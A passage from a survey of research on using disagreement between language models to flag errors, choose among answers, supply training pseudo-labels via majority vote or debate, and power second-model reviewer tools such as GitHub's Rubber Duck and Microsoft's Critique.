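Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on TruthfulQA and GSM8K to the many acceptable ways of answering. Models can therefore disagree in wording or content even when all of them are right. On GSM8K, two solutions may also read almost alike but end in different numbers, which a measure of overall similarity could miss. Adding weaker models' answers also lowered the GSM8K AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model on that benchmark, from 0.727 to 0.626, probably because the weaker models often disagreed with it when it was right.

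A weaker peer can still help, however. On TriviaQA, total uncertainty was a better warning of wrong answers than within-model uncertainty even for Qwen2.5-32B, whose peers had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, total uncertainty raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older commercial models.

Cross-model uncertainty worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. It worked worst where they had different strengths and a model's right answers often conflicted with its peers' wrong ones. Pairs of models that offer each other the most corrections in a debate may therefore also produce the most false alarms. No single signal is best for every task, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) likewise advises against treating any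 uncertainty measure as a universal detector of false statements.

### Shared errors raise no flag

If both models make the same mistake, they agree, and the user gets no warning. For example, a program could compare the two 80% accurate models from the section on theory and flag the first model's answer whenever the second model's answer is different, but it would miss every case where both give the same wrong answer.

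| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers flagged | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| First model's wrong answers that get a flag | 93% | 64% |
| First model's right answers that get a flag | 20% | 10% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.87 | 0.77 |

With overlapping errors, the program misses 36% of the first model's mistakes, though it also raises fewer false alarms.

Gorbett and Jana's measurements also show that disagreement is a weaker warning when both models are wrong. When Llama-3-8B read OLMo's answers on MMLU, average cross-model perplexity was 154 times as high for questions that only OLMo got wrong as for questions that both models got right. It was far lower for questions that both got wrong than for those that only OLMo did. Studies of real models find that they share many errors, so these methods can find some confident mistakes but cannot show that an answer is right.

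### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response to a warning is to give no answer. In the study by Hamidieh and colleagues, the better signal improved accuracy by at most a few points when models declined 20% of the questions. The benefit can be larger when the verifier is much stronger than the first model. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 42% on MMLU, but its accuracy was close to 100% on the 20% of its answers with the lowest cross-model perplexity under Qwen2.5-7B.

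A program can also send flagged questions to a stronger model. If the first model scores 60% and the stronger one 80%, sending a random half of the questions to the stronger model gives 70%, which recovers half of the gap. Gorbett and Jana averaged the recovered share over every possible proportion of questions sent. Random selection scores 0.5 on this measure, although their paper gives its score as 0. On MMLU, selection by cross-model perplexity scored 0.803, compared with 0.546 for the first model's own entropy. On GSM8K, the scores were 0.628 and 0.583. The stronger model still has to process every answer from the first model, so the method saves only the computation needed to write its own answers to the questions it isn't sent.

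If a person checks the flagged answers, the overlap between the models' errors limits the benefit. In the example above, if the reviewer corrects every flagged mistake, accuracy rises from 80% to 98.7% with independent errors, but only to 92.8% with overlapping ones. With overlapping errors, the reviewer reads 208 of every 1,000 answers and finds 128 mistakes, while another 72 are not flagged.

The fourth response is to start a debate. Yoa and colleagues built a system called LASE around their measure of doubt, which was described in the section on theory. A leading model answers first, and the program stops there if the tokens of the final answer have high probability and low entropy. Otherwise, an agent playing devil's advocate criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, one helper offers hints, and then another gives expert guidance. Neither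 helper is allowed to state a final answer.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Model and test | One answer | Vote among seven | Full debate | LASE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
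| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

In each run, LASE scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than the better of voting and full debate, and it used about a tenth as many tokens as full debate. The token savings are more convincing than the small gains in accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the mixed set, which suggests that how answers are scored also affects the results. On MATH-500, relaxing GPT-4.1-mini's trigger for help so that it fired on 43% of the questions instead of 21% raised accuracy by only a point.

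LASE uses the leader's own confidence to decide whether to start a debate, so it leaves confident errors in place. Yoa and colleagues defend this as a deliberate trade-off. They observed that forcing a debate in such cases often led the helpers to endorse the mistake, because every agent ran on the same model. A trigger based on another model's disagreement could catch some of these errors. *SELENE* (2026) comes closer to such a trigger by starting a debate when answers differ in meaning or when a model's confidence doesn't match the probability of its text. Together with a new way of combining judgements, this method cut token use by nearly 50% and improved accuracy on tests that included BoolQ.

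### Choosing between conflicting answers

Disagreement does not identify the right answer, so a person or a program still has to choose. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, call this the selection bottleneck. Let *M* be the average quality of a team's answers, and *O* the quality that a perfect selector would achieve by always choosing the best one. They define

selector quality = (quality of the chosen answers − *M*) / (*O* − *M*),

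so random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1. A mixed team beats an alternative of quality *B* only if its selector quality exceeds

(*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*).

In the earlier example with two models that were 75% and 65% accurate, *M* was 70% and *O* was 85%. To beat the better model, the selector needs a quality above (75 − 70) / (85 − 70) = 1/3.

Maryanskyy and colleagues compared several ways of getting a final answer from a team of models on 42 open-ended tasks, such as reviewing code and analysing policy. One team consisted of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either a panel of three other models picked the best answer, the team members voted, or Claude Sonnet merged the answers into one. The score is how often judges preferred the final answer to a single answer by Claude Opus, with ties counted as half.

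| Team and method | Original judges | Two independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed team, panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus, panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Mixed team, members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed team, answers merged | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original scores are inflated because the models that picked the winning answers also judged them against the baseline. With independent judges, the mixed team scored 11 points above an even result instead of 31. The order of the methods hardly changed, and merging answers remained the worst.

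The evidence that mixing models causes the gain is weaker. DeepSeek-V3p2, the only original judge whose developer had no model on the teams, scored the three copies of Opus slightly higher than the mixed team (0.619 vs. 0.595). The baseline was always Claude Opus, so the mixed team may also have won because the judges preferred answers by GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Comparing the team with each of its members alone would test this.

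Questions with known answers give a more direct measure of how well judges select answers. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), each question had eight candidate answers. Choosing the answer that judges ranked first gave 69.0% accuracy, 5.2 percentage points above a majority vote on the same candidates. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) found a similar benefit on visual puzzles. Judges that read the full reasoning solved seven more tasks than a majority vote did, and the right answers to all seven had been in the minority.

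Choosing among several answers can also lower accuracy when there is little to gain. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) drew five answers per question from Qwen3.6-35B on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. All five answers were identical on 88% of questions, and a perfect selector would have been only 3 percentage points more accurate than always using the first answer. One language-model selector corrected 5 of the 18 mistakes it could have fixed but replaced 15 of 283 right answers with wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 points overall.

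*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) points out that judges that see only the question and the answers have no outside evidence to tell a well-supported claim from a fluent false one, and proposes checking the candidate answers against retrieved documents. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) instead examines the evidence at the points where the agents' reasoning diverges, so that a well-supported minority answer can win. For panels of coding agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing no answer if the vote is unstable or the leading answer fails an independent check.

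## Training experiments that use agreement in place of correct answers

A program can also use agreement to decide what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards some of a model's answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more likely. The rewards usually depend on an answer key. In 2025, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which samples many answers to a question and uses the most frequent one as a pseudo-label in place of the key. A model can then train on questions without known answers, including those on the test it is about to take.

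### How a majority vote rewards a mistake

Suppose a model answers the rolling-circle puzzle eight times. Five of its answers are 3, which is wrong, and three are 4, which is right. One training step then works as follows:

1. The program takes 3, the most frequent answer, as the pseudo-label.
2. It gives a reward of 1 to each of the five wrong answers and 0 to each of the three right ones.
3. It subtracts the average reward (0.625) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.484). Each wrong answer ends up with a score of +0.77 and each right answer with −1.29.
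4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make text with a positive score more likely and text with a negative score less likely.

If this step raises the probability of the wrong answer from 62.5% to 70%, its chance of winning the next vote of eight rises from 76% to 87%, counting a tie as half a win. The next step then probably raises the answer's probability again, which is how confirmation bias builds up in training. Once all eight answers are the same, every reward equals the average and the question no longer affects the training, so the mistake remains.

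Training reinforces weak majorities even more strongly. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that a rewarded answer's score rises as fewer answers share the reward. If only three of the eight answers agree, each of the three scores +1.29.

### False majorities and collapse

The majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) sampled 16 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base to each of 256 mathematics problems, and the majority answer was wrong on 76 of them (30%). On the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, with 64 samples each, it was wrong on 66 (49%). In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) also found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty.

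Wilson and colleagues measured how training strengthens these mistakes. At the start, the share of answers that earned a majority reward was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were right. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the gap was 15 points. When they trained the same model on the same problems with an answer key, the gap stayed between 9 and 10 points.

Even so, majority-vote training usually raises accuracy, often by a lot. The table shows models' accuracy on each test before and after they trained on its questions without seeing the answers. The last column shows accuracy after training with one of two safeguards, explained below.

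| Model and test | Before | Majority vote | With a safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% (selective labels) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 16.8% | 26.9% (selective labels) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva | 10.1% | 14.5%, then a collapse | 41.6% (selective labels) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 21.4% | 31.6% | 29.5% (selective labels) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% (tool check) |
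| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% (tool check) |

The clearest failure is on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated. Doubling the number of sampled answers did not prevent the collapse, and that run peaked at only 10.8%. The model could do much better on these problems, since it passed 40% with selective labels, which also used no answer key.

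Some of the large gains probably come from learning to finish an answer in the required format. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 0% to 36.4%, although the model had already solved half of MATH-500 before training. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

Yan and colleagues' selective method rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that are both rare and written with above-average uncertainty. These rules protect against weak majorities but not against mistakes a model makes consistently. In the rolling-circle example, the wrong answer has 62.5% of the votes and a lead of 25 percentage points, so it would still earn the reward.

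Liao and colleagues use outside evidence instead. A verifier model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the solution's answer. Answers that match get extra votes. If a confirmed answer counted as four votes, a single confirmation would let the right answer to the puzzle win by six votes to five. Across five small models, this method improved on majority-vote training by an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points. It suits problems that a program can compute, but it depends on the verifier translating the reasoning into code correctly.

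### The "lucky hit" effect

Some rewards can be correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose two of eight answers are the same wrong answer, one is right, and five are other wrong answers, all different. The vote selects the repeated answer as the label. The five other wrong answers still get a reward of 0, as they would with an answer key, so five of the eight rewards are correct. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss this "lucky hit" effect as a reason rewards can stay accurate when labels are not.

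The effect depends on how varied the wrong answers are. In the rolling-circle example there is only one wrong answer, so all eight rewards are incorrect. The effect can also hide problems in a training run, because whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every positive reward for that question goes to a wrong answer, however many zeros are correct. When Shen and colleagues audited a run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, 94.7% of rewards were correct at the beginning and 94.2% at the end. By then, 82% of the incorrect rewards were going to wrong answers.

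### When errors cancel across questions

Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation of why majority-vote training works. A training step adds up the adjustments for a batch of questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore has little effect, but wrong labels on many questions do harm if they push the model in the same direction.

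The effect of direction follows from how vectors add up. If *N* adjustments each have length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is ρ, then

length of their sum = √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ).

If the correct adjustments for a batch of 256 questions have a ρ of 0.02, their sum has a length of 39.5. If wrong labels add 76 errors in unrelated directions (ρ = 0), the errors sum to a length of 8.7, or 22% of the correct sum. With ten times as many questions and errors, that falls to 8%. But if the errors also have a ρ of 0.02, the share is 35% in the small batch and falls only to 30% in the large one.

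For Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct adjustments had a ρ of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 on questions where it was wrong. The errors from majority voting had a ρ below 0.001, about the same as for random rewards. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected majority-vote step pointed in the same direction as the expected step with an answer key, within the margin of error. On the 76 questions with wrong labels, the combined step was still expected to improve the model's accuracy 82% of the time.

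Wilson and colleagues corrupted training rewards to separate the number of errors from their direction. They reversed some of the correct rewards for answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a rule that targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the estimated cosine between the resulting training step and the step from the correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

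| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals left the step pointing in the correct direction, but reversing the same share by length eventually turned it against that direction. A model that treats every rolling-circle problem as simple division would make related errors on many questions, and these errors would not cancel out. Errors can also accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same few questions. This may help explain the collapse on Minerva, because Yan and colleagues trained on that set for ten episodes, while Wilson and colleagues drew fresh problems from a large collection.

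Training also helped on problems outside the training set. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that were initially right became wrong.

However, training with an answer key still gave better results. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with the key. The difference was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with the key. Majority-vote training thus mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting. The training runs were short and used only one model, and the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

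### Training a model to check the majority

A second model could judge each answer in place of the vote, but its errors may share a direction. Wilson and colleagues tested an existing reward model, a model trained to score answers. The training step based on its scores had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct step, compared with 0.997 for the majority vote. The difference is small, but it means the reward model's preferences moved training slightly away from the correct direction on every question.

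Shen and colleagues trained a checker for this purpose on a separate set of problems with known answers, giving extra weight to wrong answers in the majority and correct answers in the minority. During the later training without an answer key, the checker examines the most frequent answer. If it rejects that answer, it examines the second most frequent, and if it rejects both, no answer earns a reward. On one set of responses, the checker accepted 52% of wrong answers before its own training and 18% afterwards. On a fixed set of 92,160 responses, it rewarded 73% fewer wrong answers than the majority vote did and 98% as many correct ones.

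A more capable checker helped more. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B after training on two small sets of competition problems.

| Source of the reward | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 56.1% | 20.2% |
| Vote with a Qwen3-1.7B checker | 57.1% | 21.5% |
| Vote with a Qwen3-4B checker | 59.4% | 24.8% |

Both checkers come from the same family as the model they check, so these results show the value of a better second model rather than a more different one. Training the checkers also requires an answer key. *CoVerRL* (2026) avoids the key by using one model to both write and verify answers, and it trains only on questions whose majority answer passes verification. Shen and colleagues object that the verifier learns from the model's consensus answers, so a wrong consensus can spread to the verifier too.

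### A second view made from the first model

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, create a second view without using another model. Their program samples 16 answers, then makes a temporary copy of the model and takes one training step that reduces the probability of what the model has just written. The copy gives 16 more answers, which tend to be more varied. If an answer has a frequency of *p* in the first set and *q* in the second, its score is the harmonic mean

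2*pq* / (*p* + *q*),

which is high only if the answer is reasonably common in both sets.

Suppose a wrong answer has a frequency of 0.6 in the first set and 0.1 in the second, while the right answer has 0.3 and 0.4.

| | First set | Second set | Pooled | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Right answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

A vote over the first set picks the wrong answer, and a vote over both sets combined is a tie. The harmonic mean is twice as high for the right answer as for the wrong one, because the wrong answer nearly disappeared in the second set.

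The paper includes a proof that the method selects the right answer, but the proof assumes that the temporary step weakens the wrong answer much more than the right one. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the step suppresses whatever the model was confident about, including right answers. If the two labels in the table were swapped, so that the model's initial majority answer was right, the same calculation would replace it with the wrong one.

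The choice of formula made little difference. After training on about 14,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.3% over five tests with the harmonic mean and 56.0% when only the first set voted. Pooling the two sets gave 51.5%, but this figure is doubtful because four of the five scores behind it are identical to those reported for a different experiment, which used both sets of answers in every update. The method is sensitive to the size of the temporary step. Making it about three times as large lowered the average to 50.5%.

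Averaged over eight tests, the full method beat ordinary majority-vote training by 0.7 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, 1.0 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 3.6 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The second view is only one training step away from the first, so the two are far from the independence that co-training theory requires. Du, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce a mistake if both sets of answers converge on it.

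### Models that label data for each other

A separately trained model is a more independent source of labels. In *Co-RL* (2026), two or more models solve the same unlabelled problems, and each model's majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the next model in a ring. With two models, each labels the other's data. The models can differ in family and size.

The table shows what this changes for the two 80% accurate models from the section on theory. It gives the share of questions with each outcome for the first model, taking each model's majority answer as its answer.

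| Outcome for the first model | Its own labels | Labels from the second model, independent errors | Labels from the second model, overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right majority earns the reward | 80% | 64% | 72% |
| Right majority loses the reward | 0% | 16% | 8% |
| Wrong majority earns the reward | 20% | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Wrong majority meets a right label | 0% | 16% | 8% |
| Wrong majority meets a different wrong label | 0% | 2.7% | 4.8% |

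Exchanging the labels changes which mistakes earn a reward, but the labels remain 80% accurate in every column. When the first model trains on its own labels, it earns a reward for all of its wrong majority answers. Training on the second model's labels limits this to the wrong answers that both models share.

The drawback is that some correct majority answers lose their reward. This often does no harm, because if the second model's wrong answer never appears among the first model's samples, all the rewards for that question are zero and the question has no effect on training. If the wrong answer does appear, training makes the first model more likely to give it.

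When two models disagree on a question, each moves towards the other's answer. If one model's majority answer is 3 and the other's is 4, the first learns from the label 4 and the second from the label 3. For both to improve, training on the right labels has to help them on other questions, while the effects of the wrong labels cancel out. A convincing test would compare mutual labelling with models that label their own data, using the same number of samples. It would also check whether the stronger model improves, because the weaker one might gain just by copying it.

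The best evidence that a difference between models helps in training comes from Goel and colleagues, who studied training in which a small, weak model (the supervisor) labels data for a larger, stronger one (the student). In earlier work by Collin Burns and colleagues, the student often became more accurate than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on each of 15 datasets and compared each student's improvement with its similarity to the supervisor, measured by CAPA. Students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors (p < 0.01).

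They attribute this to complementary knowledge. A weak supervisor can be right on some questions that the student gets wrong, and the student can learn from those labels. An equally accurate supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the student has less to teach. This matches the table above, where overlapping errors halve the share of wrong majority answers that are paired with a correct label. However, the result is a correlation across tasks, which can also differ in other ways that affect how much a student learns.

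### Training on the outcome of a debate

A debate can also supply the pseudo-label. In *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025), three agents debate each question until they agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, a majority vote decides. The resulting answer is the label for training a single model, which earns 2 points for matching it and up to 1 more for correct formatting and brevity. After training, the model answers alone, so users do not have to run a debate for every question.

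The table shows accuracy on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K.

| Model | Original | Three-agent debate | Single model after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

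The trained models gained an average of 8.9 points and scored 2.4 points higher than the debates. On GSM8K, five of the six models improved, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.4 points. Models trained on GSM8K also tended to improve on three tests of science and common-sense questions, though the smallest model's scores fell on two of them.

A second round of debate and training raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points and often lowered it. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus but stayed well above its starting level. The first round may have already taught the model most of what the debates contained. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the losses to forgetting, which was worse when they sampled the small model's answers with more randomness.

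The baselines were the original model and the debate itself, so the results do not show that debate produces better labels than a plain vote, which also leads to large gains in the experiments above. The questions on which the agents agreed from the start also seem to have been useful for training. Training on all the questions gave an average of 4.4 points more than training only on those the agents debated because their first answers differed, though the smaller amount of data could account for some of that difference.

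Srivastava and colleagues also compared the debate accuracy of mixed panels and same-model panels. Mixed panels did better when their members were about equally accurate. When one member was stronger, the panel's accuracy moved towards that member's. Both findings agree with the debate experiments in the earlier sections.

### Opposition from the model itself

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) dispute that training needs a second model. Their method, Self-Disagreement, teaches a model when to keep its answer and when to change it. The model first answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context, whether or not the answer is right. After that, it returns to its first role, judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer.

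This method bases its rewards on an answer key rather than on agreement. The model earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It loses 0.5 points if it abandons a correct answer or rejects a correct objection. A correct final answer counts double if both earlier answers were wrong. The program never rewards or penalises the opposing argument, so the model has no incentive to weaken its objections.

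The researchers tested the models on 327 questions with 17 challengers, including recent commercial models. Before training, the models tended to defer to the challenger regardless of its answer.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends right when only its own answer was right | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Ends right when only the challenger was right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

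The trained models made far fewer corruptions but also fewer recoveries. Accuracy after the challenge rose by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma. Abbasloo and Cheng divided these gains into two parts, one from better first answers and one from better decisions in the same situation. Better decisions accounted for 11.1 of Qwen's points and 14.8 of Gemma's. Ordinary training for correct answers improved Qwen's first answers but made its decisions slightly worse.

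The researchers also varied the source of the opposition. The table shows how much each kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy after a challenge across nine public benchmarks, from 50.0% without training.

| Training | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Reward for the first answer only | 0.1 points |
| A second attempt without opposition | 0.8 points |
| The model judges its own answer, then revises | 2.4 points |
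| Opposition that ignores the content of the answer | 2.7 points |
| Opposition from Qwen3-14B | 5.1 points |
| Opposition from the model itself | 5.9 points |

Real opposition to the answer mattered, but an outside opponent did no better than the model itself. Self-opposition was not clearly better either, since the intervals for the last two rows overlap. The outside opponent, Qwen3-14B, is a larger model from the same family. A model from another family might raise objections that neither Qwen model would, but the experiment did not test this.

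A strong second model also remains useful after training. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave each model the same first answers and the same objections from Gemini-3.8-flash, the untrained Qwen averaged 52.3% over the nine benchmarks and the trained one 66.4%. With objections from Claude Haiku 4.5, the trained model averaged 55.5%, about the same as the 55.9% it reached by arguing with itself. The model had learned to weigh objections without outside help, but its final accuracy still depended on how often the challenger offered a right answer.

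## Products that ask a second model, and the people who read the result

Several companies now offer tools that consult a second model while a user works. In one design, a model from another family criticises a plan or draft before the work continues, and a model usually makes the final decision. In another, two or more models answer separately and a further model lists where they agree and differ, which leaves much of the final decision to a person.

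### A critic for a coding agent

In April 2026, GitHub released Rubber Duck as an experimental feature of Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The name comes from programmers' habit of explaining their code to a rubber duck to notice their own mistakes. When the user chose a Claude model to do the work, GPT-5.4 reviewed it.

Copilot can request a review after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, after writing tests but before running them, or when it gets stuck in a loop. The user can also ask for a review at any time. GitHub expects reviews to help most at the planning stage, because later work builds on the plan. In one of GitHub's examples, the reviewer found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which silently removed three of four categories from every search.

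The reviewer can read the project's files but not edit them. It sorts problems by severity and suggests fixes, and the main agent decides what to do with them, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer always wrote the final program, which let GPT-5.5 break working solutions by Claude. GitHub's design may prevent some of this damage, but it also allows the main agent to ignore valid criticism.

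### What "74.7% of the gap" means

GitHub tested the feature on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large coding problems from real open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. How many points the reviewer added depends on the size of that gap. For example, if Sonnet alone solved 40% of the problems, the reviewer would have added about 3 percentage points if Opus solved 44%, and about 15 if Opus solved 60%.

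GitHub did not publish the absolute scores, but its other results suggest the gain was small. On problems that span at least three files and would normally take at least 70 steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. GitHub says the reviewer tends to help more on difficult problems, so the gain over the whole benchmark was probably below 3.8 points. In that case, the gap between Sonnet and Opus was at most about 5 points (3.8 / 0.747). GitHub gave no margin of error for any of these figures.

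The test measures performance on whole tasks, including whether Copilot asks for help at a useful moment and acts on the answer. Customers need to know this, and most of the debate experiments do not measure it. However, the test does not show why the score rose. The reviewer could have helped because it came from another family, because any second look would have helped, or because GPT-5.4 was better than Sonnet at these problems. GitHub did not report how Sonnet performed when reviewing its own work in a fresh session, a comparison that would have measured the value of a second look. It also reported no score for GPT-5.4 alone, so we cannot tell whether the pair did better than its stronger member.

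A second model from the same family can help too. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool that lets Sonnet or the smaller Haiku consult Opus when it reaches a decision it can't resolve. Opus replies with a short plan or correction. On 300 coding problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with Opus 4.6 as its adviser than alone, and the cost per task fell by 11.9%. But in the run with the adviser, Sonnet also received a special prompt and didn't use its thinking mode, so the adviser wasn't the only difference between the two runs.

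Anthropic's test with Haiku does not have this problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with advice from Opus, with thinking turned off in both runs. A large gain is therefore possible with an adviser from the same model family. Anthropic and GitHub used different benchmarks, so comparing their gains does not show which kind of adviser is better.

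### Independent evidence on reviewers

No independent test of Rubber Duck separates these causes, but two of the studies described earlier used similar pairs of models. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 got most of the benefit of Claude's review by reviewing its own drafts. Self-review was also cheaper, with each additional program that passed the tests costing about $0.95, compared with about $1.40 when Claude was the reviewer. The experiment used self-contained programming problems, so the costs may differ in daily use.

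Song's study of planted errors shows why the main agent should not accept every criticism. Reviewers from other model families labelled 70.0% of the planted errors they found as major or critical, but gave the same labels to 54.7% of their false alarms. An agent that acts on every serious warning would also act on many mistaken ones. Song counted any finding that matched no planted error as a false alarm, so some of these warnings may have been about real defects.

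Using a different family can also create false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from these reviewers (9.4%) to gaps or biases in the reviewer's own knowledge. Of those 187, 136 were objections that a feature or tool associated with the writer's model did not exist. These numbers are rough because Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not check the results by hand.

In May 2026, GitHub added a Claude reviewer to Rubber Duck for sessions that run on GPT models and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. Microsoft added the feature, still labelled experimental, to its code editor in August (*Visual Studio Code 1.135*, 2026). Neither announcement included a new evaluation. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, it mattered which model reviewed the other, so GitHub would need to test each direction separately.

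Review by a different product is still uncommon. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that AI agents wrote between January 2024 and April 2026, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests receiving both kinds of review.

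These figures are for products, not the models they run on. Copilot can run on Claude or GPT, so a Copilot review of Copilot's code may involve two model families, while a review of one product's code by another may involve only one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could identify only agents that left a recognisable signature, so their counts are lower bounds. They measured how often agents reviewed each other's code and how the agents commented on it, but not whether the reviews found real errors.

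### Microsoft's Critique and Council

In March 2026, Microsoft added both designs to Researcher, an agent that searches the web and a company's documents and then writes a report. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, says the two modes use models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In Critique, one model plans the research, gathers sources and writes a draft. A second model checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report answers the whole request, and whether evidence supports each key claim. It then writes an improved version. This gives the reviewer more control over the result than Rubber Duck has, although Microsoft says the reviewer should strengthen the report without becoming a second author.

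Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. GPT-5.2 graded each report against a list of criteria, and Microsoft averaged five runs per task. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the original DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft also gives this lead as 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. The reviewer may not account for the whole lead, because the two products may also differ in their search tools, prompts and computation.

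A more useful comparison is with Researcher running on a single model, where Critique improved the breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. Citation quality also improved. If Microsoft measured these gains on the same scale as the total score, the reviewer added at most 3.33 points, and the rest of the lead over Perplexity came from other differences between the products. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields.

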